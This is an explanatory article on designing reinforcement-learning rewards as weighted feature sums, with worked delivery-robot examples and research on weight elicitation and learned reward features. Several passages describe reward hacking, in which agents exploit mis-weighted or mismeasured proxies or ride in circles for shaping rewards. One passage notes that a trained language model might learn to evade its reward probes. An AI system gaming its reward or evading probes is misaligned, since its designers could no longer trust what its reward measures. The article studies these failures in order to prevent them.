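# Rewards built from weighted features, and how errors in the weights change the learned policy

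## What does it mean to give a feature a weight in a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that a number, the reward, is as high as possible. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces this number, which is called the reward function. In a board game, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win. Most practical tasks involve several concerns at once, so designers often list measurable properties of the behaviour (features), multiply each by a number (its weight), and add up the results to get the reward.

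In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving to show why the weights are hard to specify. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay well away from the curb and pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed and not change lanes too often. These goals are easy to list, but both researchers, who could drive competently, doubted that they could state the weights for driving well.

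Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three routes to a customer. Each route has a duration and an expected number of near-misses with pedestrians per trip, where 0.30 means an average of three near-misses in every ten trips. The penalty for a trip is its minutes plus c times its near-misses, and after careful thought the designer believes c should be 50.

| Route | Minutes | Expected near-misses | Cost at c = 50 |
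|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 25 |
| B | 14 | 0.10 | 19 |
| C | 22 | 0.02 | 23 |

Route B is the best. The reward is the cost with its sign reversed, so the weights are −1 on minutes and −50 on near-misses. Setting c to 50 means accepting up to 50 extra minutes of travel to avoid one near-miss.

### From single steps to whole policies

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. Following a policy takes the agent through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and each state s has a list of feature values φ(s). With w for the list of weights, the reward in a state is

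$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value of a policy π is its expected return, the average over everything that chance might do. Abbeel and Ng rewrite that value in two moves:

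$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they can be factored out of both the sum and the average. This leaves μ(π), the list of the policy's feature expectations, where each feature expectation is the expected discounted total of one feature. For a short trip without discounting, a route's feature expectations are its entries in the middle columns of the table, such as (10, 0.30) for route A.

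So a policy affects the reward only through μ. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that different policies can have the same feature expectations. Such policies earn the same reward under any weights. Suppose one robot travels route B at a steady pace while another races ahead and then idles in the doorway, and both average 14 minutes and 0.10 near-misses. They earn the same reward for every value of c, so a designer who objects to the racing needs to add a feature that distinguishes them.

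Abbeel and Ng also use this to show that if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, then the policies' values differ by at most ε. This bound holds for all such weights, even if they are unknown.

### Only the ratios count

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, expressing the robot's cost in seconds instead of minutes multiplies both weights by 60, to 60 per minute and 3,000 per near-miss. The three routes then have costs of 1,500, 1,140 and 1,380, and route B still has the lowest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states this result for environments with any dynamics. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that only the direction of the weight vector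 matters, so a reward with n features has n − 1 numbers to get right. The robot's reward has two features, so it has one such number, c. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the other weights, as the 50 on near-misses does relative to the 1 on minutes.

Rescaling the weights can change the policy when the training method deliberately keeps some randomness in it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of policy unchanged. For policies that choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, rescaling is not one of those changes. If the robot picks each route with probability proportional to exp(−0.5 × cost), it takes B on about 84% of trips. Doubling both weights raises that share to about 98%, even though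 the ratio between them stays the same.

Some features can have any weight without changing the optimal policy. One kind starts from a potential Φ, which gives each state a score, such as closeness to the customer's door. The feature is then γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, these terms cancel in pairs over a long run and leave a constant that depends only on the starting point. *Calculus on MDPs* gives the derivation for this technique, called potential shaping, which designers use to speed up learning. Someone checking a reward for dangerous weights can skip a feature of this form if they are concerned only with the optimal policy.

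### Why designers add the features up

A weighted sum of several rewards is itself a single reward, so any standard algorithm can train on it. This is usually the first argument for using a plain sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) presents the same fact as a drawback: if the combination always reduces to one ordinary reward, splitting it into objectives gains nothing over using one reward function from the start. That objection seems right about training but wrong about design, because someone still has to decide what goes into the sum.

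The other attraction of a weighted sum is that its weights are easy to read. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes it as the most common method of combining objectives, and notes that designers can state the weights as percentages. The effects of the weights are harder to read, though. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. In the robot example, doubling c from 15 to 30 moves the robot from route A to route B and cuts near-misses by two thirds, but doubling it from 25 to 50 changes nothing, because B is the best route at both values.

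A weighted sum also restricts the reward less than it appears to, because the features can be any nonlinear functions the designer chooses. If a parcel is worthless after 20 minutes, the designer can add a feature that equals 1 when the trip runs over 20 minutes and 0 otherwise. The reward then drops abruptly at 20 minutes but is still linear in its weights. Shi and Knox trace this defence of linear rewards to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also acknowledge that their own method for fitting weights relies on geometry that makes sense only for linear rewards, so part of their argument is convenience.

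### A surplus on one feature pays for a deficit on another

The main drawback of adding features together is that a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in any other. At c = 50, saving five minutes offsets an extra 0.1 near-misses on any route, however dangerous it already is. A shortcut through a crowded lobby that takes 1 minute with 0.35 expected near-misses would have a weighted total of 18.5, so it would beat B even though it is more dangerous than all three original routes.

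Statisticians who build composite indices, such as rankings of countries by well-being, have the same worry. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) separate components that can compensate for each other from components that cannot. They give life expectancy as an example of the second kind, because a high national income per head should not make up for early death. An index that simply adds its components cannot rule out that kind of compensation.

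Under a strict priority for safety, time only breaks ties between equally safe routes. Theorists call this a lexicographic ordering. A very large weight on near-misses comes close to it. With only three routes on the map, a large enough c always selects C. But whatever c the designer picks, a safer route could prevent so few near-misses and take so many extra minutes that a faster route would get the higher reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite lexicographic ordering as a form of preference that no single number can represent.

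Vamplew and colleagues also point out that some reasonable compromises are never the best option under any choice of weights. Suppose route B had 0.25 near-misses instead of 0.10. It would still be a reasonable middle option, faster than C and safer than A. But no value of c would make it the best route, because it would beat A only when c is above 80 and beat C only when c is below about 35. Such a point lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option matches on every count and beats on at least one.

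*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that seems to contradict this. It shows that for stationary policies (rules that do not change over time), every Pareto-optimal point can be recovered by some set of weights. Both claims are true, but they differ on whether the robot may randomise. A robot that takes A on two thirds of trips and C on the rest averages 14 minutes and about 0.21 near-misses, which is better than the altered B on both measures. The altered B is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once mixtures count as options. The mixture may still not suit a customer who wants every parcel within a quarter of an hour, since a good average is no use to them. The weights also do not determine which mixture the robot uses, because at a c of about 43, where A and C tie, every mixture of the two scores the same.

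Non-linear rules can select the compromise directly. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* describes the Chebyshev rule, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and picks the option with the smallest score. If the ideal is 10 minutes and 0.02 near-misses, and the weights are still 1 and 50, A scores 14, the altered B scores 11.5 and C scores 12, so the rule picks the altered B.

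### True reward, proxy reward and the ways they come apart

The true reward is an idealisation that would express what the designer wants. Abbeel and Ng suggest, half seriously, that the true reward for driving is perhaps our personal happiness, which in practice is hard to write as a function of what the car can sense. The proxy reward is the one used in training.

Regret is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy in use. If the robot's true reward is the original one, with c at 50, and B has 0.10 near-misses, then a robot on B has a regret of 0, on C a regret of 4, and on A a regret of 6, in units equivalent to minutes.

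Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing hard for a proxy tends to produce results that satisfy the proxy but fail the goal it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to Goodhart's work of 1975. As a minimal example, suppose the designer sets c to 10 by mistake and the robot at first knows only routes B and C. It takes B, which has a proxy cost of 15. After searching further, it finds route A, which has a proxy cost of 13, and switches. This lowers the proxy cost by 2 but raises the true cost from 19 to 25.

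That was an example of misweighting, in which the proxy has the right features but the wrong relative weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the word in the same sense in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. A wrong weight is not always harmful. At c = 40 the robot still takes B, and it changes route only when c crosses a switching threshold, a value at which a different policy becomes optimal.

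Leaving out a feature is a different mistake, and adjusting the weights does not fix it in general. Suppose route B runs under the windows of a hospital ward, and the noise is as bad as 10 lost minutes. The true totals for A, B and C are now 25, 29 and 23, which puts B last. No positive c gives that ranking on minutes and near-misses alone. The mixture of A and C that takes as long as B on average has twice as many near-misses, so B always beats at least one of them. A huge c would make the robot choose C, the right route here, but only by overstating the harm of a near-miss everywhere else the robot goes. A more flexible formula does not help either. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, stress that the choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn, whether it combines them with a sum or with a neural network.

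Leaving a feature out of a reward function is sometimes harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true reward's ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that counts only the attic can reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

The remaining error is using a feature that does not measure what it is named for. Suppose the robot detects near-misses with a forward-facing sensor, but people on route A mostly step out of side doors. The log shows 0.05 near-misses per trip, while the true figure is 0.30. Even with c correctly set to 50, route A's total penalty appears to be only 12.5, so the robot takes it, with a regret of 6. Because A appears both faster and safer than B in the log, the robot would choose A for any positive c.

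Pan and colleagues classify errors a little differently. Their "ontological" errors include a traffic controller that maximises average speed instead of minimising commute time, which is a measurement error in this report's terms, and a pandemic policy whose proxy ignores political cost, which is a missing feature. A separate class, "scope", covers proxies that measure the right thing over too small an area, such as a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion into local streets.

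## What does a rating of "very important" tell a reward function?

Few people could say offhand that avoiding one near-miss is worth 50 minutes of a robot's time. A designer is more likely to give importance ratings, such as "very important" for safety and "slightly important" for speed, which a five-point form might count as 5 and 1. The reward function needs an exchange rate between minutes and near-misses, which these ratings don't provide.

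Suppose the designer rates safety as five times as important as speed and uses the ratings as weights, 5 on near-misses and 1 on minutes. Then c is 5, which means the delivery robot accepts at most five extra minutes to avoid a near-miss. It therefore takes route A, the fastest and most dangerous of the three.

### Units and ranges

A change of units can cause a similar error. Suppose the designer correctly sets c to 50, and a colleague then changes the log to count near-misses per 100 trips. The entries for A, B and C become 30, 10 and 2, so the weight should fall to 0.5. If it stays at 50, the robot treats one near-miss as worth 5,000 minutes and switches from B to C.

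"Equally important" has no units to get wrong, but the designer still has to interpret it. One common reading gives each feature the same influence over its full range. The routes differ by up to 12 minutes and up to 0.28 near-misses, so c is 12/0.28, or about 43. With that value the robot takes B, and the rule seems to work.

Then someone adds a fourth route to the map, with 46 minutes and 0.02 near-misses. Nobody would use it, because C is just as safe and 24 minutes quicker. But it widens the range of minutes to 36, which raises c to about 129, so the robot switches to C. A useless route that is as quick as A but has 1.50 near-misses would instead widen the range of near-misses and lower c to about 8.

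| Case | c, in minutes per near-miss | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 5 and 1 as weights | 5 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 22.1 | A |
| Near-misses per 100 trips, weight still 50 | 5,000 | 1,510 | 514 | 122 | C |
| "Equally important", three routes | 43 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 22.9 | B |
| The same, plus the 46-minute route | 129 | 48.6 | 26.9 | 24.6 | C |
| The same, plus the route with 1.50 near-misses | 8 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 22.2 | A |

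In the last three rows the designer holds exactly the same opinion, and the robot ends up on three different routes.

### Asking about swings

Decision analysts, who help people choose among options with several attributes, have worked on this problem for decades. Their standard method is to ask about specific changes instead of importance in general. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes the procedure. The decision-maker imagines an option with the worst available level of every attribute, then picks the attribute they would most like to improve to its best level. That improvement, or swing, scores 100, and they rate the other swings against it to get the swing weights.

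For the robot, the imaginary worst route takes 22 minutes and has 0.30 near-misses. A designer who thinks a near-miss is worth 50 minutes should value the safety swing at 0.28 × 50 = 14 minutes, a little more than the 12 minutes on offer from the time swing. So near-misses score 100 and minutes score about 86. Dividing each swing weight by its range gives the weight for the reward function:

$$c = \frac{100/0.28}{85.7/12} = 50.$$

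Adding the 46-minute route to the map widens the range of times to 36 minutes. The same designer should then give 100 to time and about 39 to near-misses, and dividing by the new ranges gives 50 again. Useless options therefore do no harm, as long as people adjust their answers by the right amount when the ranges change.

In experiments, people mostly adjust their weights too little when the attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found too small an adjustment under both methods they tested. On their index, where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none, Monat gives the average as 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat reports index scores of 0.12 for direct ratings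 of importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for questions about trade-offs between attributes. But the trade-off questions introduced a different bias by putting more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

A partial adjustment is sometimes enough. If the designer repeats the old answers of 100 and 86 after the 46-minute route appears, c is 150 and the robot takes C. A full adjustment would triple the relative weight on time, but if the designer only doubles it, c is 75 and the robot still stays on B.

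In Monat's car example, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, therefore gets 10 on price for being $200 cheaper than the most expensive. It scores 7.0 overall, against 3.0 for the Accord, which is the best car on everything else. (Monat's text has 0.3 for the Accord, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) Even with an adjustment of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weights, the Cavalier wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

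A likely reason the ratings change so little when the range changes is that people already have a range in mind. Someone who calls price very important when buying a car is probably thinking of the gap between cheap cars and expensive ones. In six experiments by Beattie and Baron, described in Monat's review, ranges affected the weights only once, when participants used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that they could not connect to anything they knew.

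Monat's remedy is to use the range people already have in mind. The decision-maker names a terrible price and an excellent one, which are scored 0 and 10, and ordinary importance ratings serve as the weights. Monat tried this on 42 students and staff, with three cars priced within $200 of each other. Swing weights ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn for six of them, and the new method did so for none. Monat counts the six as errors, which is debatable because the Saturn cost $100 more for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style, and a buyer might reasonably prefer to save the $100. Monat also designed the test around a heavily weighted attribute with a tiny range, where swing weights should do worst.

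The choice of endpoints also affects how much each feature counts. In Monat's experiment, people's idea of a terrible price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. For the robot, "equally important" gives a c of 60 on fixed scales of 0 to 60 minutes and 0 to 1 near-misses. If the time scale is 0 to 30 minutes instead, c is 30. Still, fixed endpoints seem better for reinforcement learning, because the designer rarely has a complete table of options and the range of a feature in the data depends on which policies the agent has tried so far.

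### When equal weights are good enough

A designer might reasonably weight every feature equally instead. The best-known defence of equal weights, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), reviews studies that predict an outcome from several scores. One study predicted how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students, using entrance exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the later ratings. Predictions using weights fitted by regression reached 0.38 when tested on fresh data, and those using equal weights reached 0.48.

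Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four real prediction problems for which Dawes gives comparable figures. Random weights, constrained only to have the right sign, did about as well on average as formulas fitted to the experts' own judgments. One reason is that fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor. Another is that different weightings of the same scores tend to produce similar totals. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

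Dawes standardised the scores before weighting them equally, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and called equal weights on raw scores "nonsensical". So equal weighting still involves a conversion. For the three routes, this conversion gives a c of about 42, and a useless route would change that figure as it changed the one based on ranges.

The agreement between weightings also depends on how the scores relate to each other. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the two totals have a correlation of

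$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r},$$

which falls to zero at r = −0.8. Across the robot's three routes, minutes and near-misses have a correlation of about −0.91, and the two totals then have a correlation of about −0.4. B is still the best under both, but A and C swap places.

Strong negative correlations between features are much more common in optimisation than in prediction. An admissions office scores whoever applies, and applicants with good grades often have good test scores too. An optimiser chooses from the Pareto front, where, with two features, a gain on one always means a loss on the other. The correlation between two sets of scores also measures their agreement over all the cases, whereas an agent acts only on the highest-ranked option, so a small ranking error at the top can matter more than a large one further down.

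Dawes also describes a case where equal weights helped settle a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the parties could not agree on how to weigh its ability to stop an attacker against the harm it might do. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders, then weighted the three equally. The winning bullet was more effective than the old one and less likely to injure, and all sides accepted it. The weights deserve only part of the credit, because Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto front, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of them. He also notes that the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Equal weights on the three features therefore gave harm close to two thirds of the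 total weight, which may not be what any of the parties would have asked for.

### Learned features have no natural unit

People can count minutes and near-misses, but many rewards now include learned features, which a trained network computes. The scale of these features is an arbitrary result of training. If a network's score for "closeness to pedestrians" doubles in every situation and its weight halves, the reward does not change.

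Features can also mix. Suppose the reward is 3f₁ + f₂, and let g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂. Then 2g₁ + g₂ is the same reward. The ratio of the weights is 3 to 1 in one version and 2 to 1 in the other, and no amount of data about which behaviour people prefer could tell the two apart. In general, for any invertible matrix M,

$$w\cdot\phi = (M^{-\top}w)\cdot(M\phi).$$

So the weight on a learned feature means nothing until something else fixes the features themselves.

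In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) set the units of their features by convention. They start from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A sparse autoencoder then represents the network's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weight on a feature for calculations and programming is +0.000801, and the weight on one for harmful advice is −0.000877. Training keeps each feature's direction at length 1, which fixes the scale mathematically. Taken literally, the weights imply that one unit of harmful advice cancels about 1.1 units of calculations and programming, but nobody knows what a unit of either corresponds to in the text of an answer.

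The feature names are also imprecise. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing text that activated each feature. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about sausages. A designer who rated "ethical considerations" as very important would also raise the reward for polite sign-offs.

Adjusting a feature's weight mainly changes the scores of the answers that feature is relevant to. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety, rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for other answers barely changed. But they measured the change in the reward, which doesn't show how a policy trained on that reward would behave.

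Other researchers avoid comparing magnitudes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, normalises each internal feature separately and does not compare their sizes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, measures the angle between a concept's direction inside the network and the direction that raises the reward. In Skywork, a public reward model, the cosine of that angle is 0.340 for "agreement". The paper describes this as a "near-pure linear copy", which seems too strong, since a cosine of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the reward direction's squared length. The same model penalises flattering agreement, so a designer who rated "agreement" as important would need to say which kind.

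### Counting one concern twice

Learned features often overlap. Suppose the robot's designer adds a learned score for pedestrian discomfort, and its values on the three routes match the near-miss counts. Giving both features a weight of 50 then has the same effect as setting c to 100, where B and C tie. If the designer added a third matching feature with the same weight, the robot would take C.

The reward model in *SparseRM* (2025), for example, selects the internal features that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On a test of truthfulness, four of its top ten features concern whether a statement is correct. Someone who rated all ten as equally important would give correctness about 40% of the weight, probably without meaning to.

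In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) found that features overlapped in a driving simulator. They combined four handwritten features, one of which rewarded driving straight along the road, with a fifth that a small network learned from each person's choices between pairs of trajectories. The fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. But for at least one participant it peaked sharply when the car drove straight, so the reward counted heading twice. A second learned feature added little but redundancy. Such overlap is harmless when the weights are fitted to the same data, because the fit can lower one weight to allow for the other, but it causes trouble when someone rates the features one at a time.

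### Drift, and the limits of normalising

A learned feature can also change after someone has chosen its weight. If a retrained version of the robot's vision network gives the same scenes scores three times as high, a c of 50 has the effect of 150, and the robot moves from B to C. Katz and colleagues had this problem during training because every update to the network could make the existing weights wrong, so they refitted the weights every 20 passes through the data. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), another study of flattery, uses the same dictionary of features for a language model before and after its final training. This makes the two sets of measurements comparable, although the activity they measure may have changed.

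The usual precaution is to normalise the features by dividing each one by its range or standard deviation before applying the weights. Katz and colleagues did something similar by squashing the learned feature into the interval from −1 to 1, to match the hand-written ones. Normalising removes the effect of units, so it would have made the switch to near-misses per 100 trips harmless. If the system recomputes the scale after retraining, normalising also corrects for a feature whose values have simply grown larger. It does not reveal whether two features measure the same thing or whether a feature's name is wrong.

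Recomputing the scale can also produce ties that ignore how much the routes differ. Suppose the robot stops using route A early in training, and the system updates the ranges from recent trips on B and C. The ranges shrink to 8 minutes and 0.08 near-misses, so "equally important" now means a c of 100, and B and C tie. Two routes that trade one concern against the other always tie under this rule, because each is ahead by the full range on one feature and behind by the full range on the other. B and C would still tie if C prevented ten times as many near-misses.

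### Rewards read from inside a language model

Some designs avoid a single fixed list of weights. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds its reward from concepts with human-readable names, and a network sets their weights for each prompt. This fits how people talk about importance, since brevity matters more in some answers than in others, but it leaves designers no single set of weights to check. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) instead takes the reward from signals inside the model, for systems that look up documents before they answer.

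Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, give the fullest results for this approach. Their goal was to reduce hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact, in the open language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, find factual claims and estimate the probability that each is false. When a claim looks false, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate grades from the larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimate the probability that the retraction or correction has solved the problem. That probability is the central term of the reward.

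Using a probability solves much of the units problem. Prasad and colleagues checked that the probes were well calibrated, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to success about 80% of the time and has a meaning outside the network. Calibration does not determine how much a retraction should count relative to a correction, and retractions are easier to learn. The researchers specified the mix they wanted, 60 corrections to 40 retractions, instead of rating the two, and let training adjust the weight to maintain it.

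The reward is the probe's score multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. Making every value of one score ten times larger changes no rankings, so the scores don't have to share a unit. If one score is zero, high scores on the others can't make up for it. The formula still includes a judgment of importance, because multiplying the scores gives the same rankings as adding their logarithms with equal weights. A 10% drop in legibility therefore lowers the reward as much as a 10% drop in the chance that the correction is right.

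The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade everything. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the evaluation could have missed consistent mistakes in the labels, although the researchers also audited samples by hand.

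To prevent drift, they computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. When they ran the same probes on the trained model's activity, the success rates for corrections and retractions had hardly changed, though they checked only one training run. Training lasted only 360 steps, and they accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with more optimisation.

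## How well do people set the weights by hand?

Designers who doubt their first guess at the weights usually improve it by trial and error. They train an agent on the guessed reward, watch what it does, change the weights that seem at fault and train again. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. In 2026, Shi and Knox still described it as common practice among experts.

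### Four weights in a small grid

Booth and colleagues tested how well the method works with a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and on every step the agent receives the reward for its current state. This is a weighted sum of four features, each equal to 1 in one of the states and 0 in the others.

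The 30 participants had all used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. They had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. All but one chose a more elaborate reward than they needed, since a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

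Sixteen of the 30 people (53%) submitted rewards that did not express the task. The researchers computed the best policy for each reward directly, so these failures don't depend on how well an agent learned. Twenty-five of the rewards led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward shows why the distance between water and food matters. It gave −0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the smaller version of the grid, the walk from water to food can take nine steps. A successful trip then consists of nine steps out at 0.5, about ten steps of eating at 1 until the agent gets thirsty again, and nine steps back at −0.05. The total is roughly 14 points in 28 steps, the same as the agent would earn by staying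 at the water and drinking. But on about 61% of attempts the agent gets thirsty on the way out and has to turn back, so it does better never to leave the water. When the walk takes three steps, a successful trip earns about 11 points in 16 steps, compared with 8 for drinking, and the agent goes to eat.

The same participant had described this problem aloud during the session, warning that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food.

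Most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. This resembles the problem with importance ratings. A designer can correctly judge that eating is better than drinking without knowing how many steps of drinking should be worth one step of eating.

### What a bad policy can mean

Designers who tune weights by trial and error look for mistakes in the weights by watching the agent's behaviour, but bad behaviour can have other causes. Suppose the delivery robot's designer has correctly set c, the penalty in minutes for one near-miss, to 50, but the robot never happens to try route B during training. It settles on C, which takes 22 minutes. The designer concludes that the penalty is too high and halves it to 25, and the robot switches to A, the most dangerous route. No value of c will make the robot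 take B, because it never explored that route. Too little training can produce much the same behaviour, for example if the robot has tried B only twice and met a crowd both times.

A designer who keeps whichever weights train best can also end up with weights that suit only one algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants, and counted the steps each agent spent not hungry during training, out of a possible million. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They chose this example for its extreme gap, which narrowed in 30 new runs to averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

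The overall rankings hardly agreed either. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a larger test of 5,196 rewards with a single algorithm, the rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averaged only ten runs. A lower discount factor can also change which policy is best, so that comparison doesn't measure only differences in learning.

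Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test is harsh because it ignores the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. Someone who correctly picked the best reward for that setup could still count as having overfitted.

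One recommendation is to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then change the second version as needed and still use the first for evaluation.

### Additions that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards meant to speed up learning can easily change what the agent ends up doing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles. A delivery robot would have the same incentive if it earned a point for every metre it moved closer to the customer and lost none for moving away. It could earn 20 points a lap indefinitely by driving 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back.

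Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this. The safe form is potential shaping, which rewards changes in the potential Φ. Over a run of T steps, its terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is minus the distance to the customer and there is no discounting, the robot gains 20 points on the first half of its lap and loses them on the second. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be sure it is harmless.

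In a task that ends, the term for the final state remains, so the added reward depends on where the agent stops. Designers usually prevent this by setting the potential to zero in every final state.

With that precaution, a designer can tune the weight of a potential term purely for learning speed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that any gain in speed depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase it. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the robot learned only marginally faster with potential terms than with ordinary shaping terms, but that the potential terms were much less sensitive to scaling.

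### Comparing the weights with an expert's ranking

A designer can also check the weights before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A trajectory is the record of one run, and an expert looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better. The coefficient measures how far the total rewards put the same pairs in the same order:

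$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's judgment. The result is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Booth and colleagues also used it to compare their rankings.

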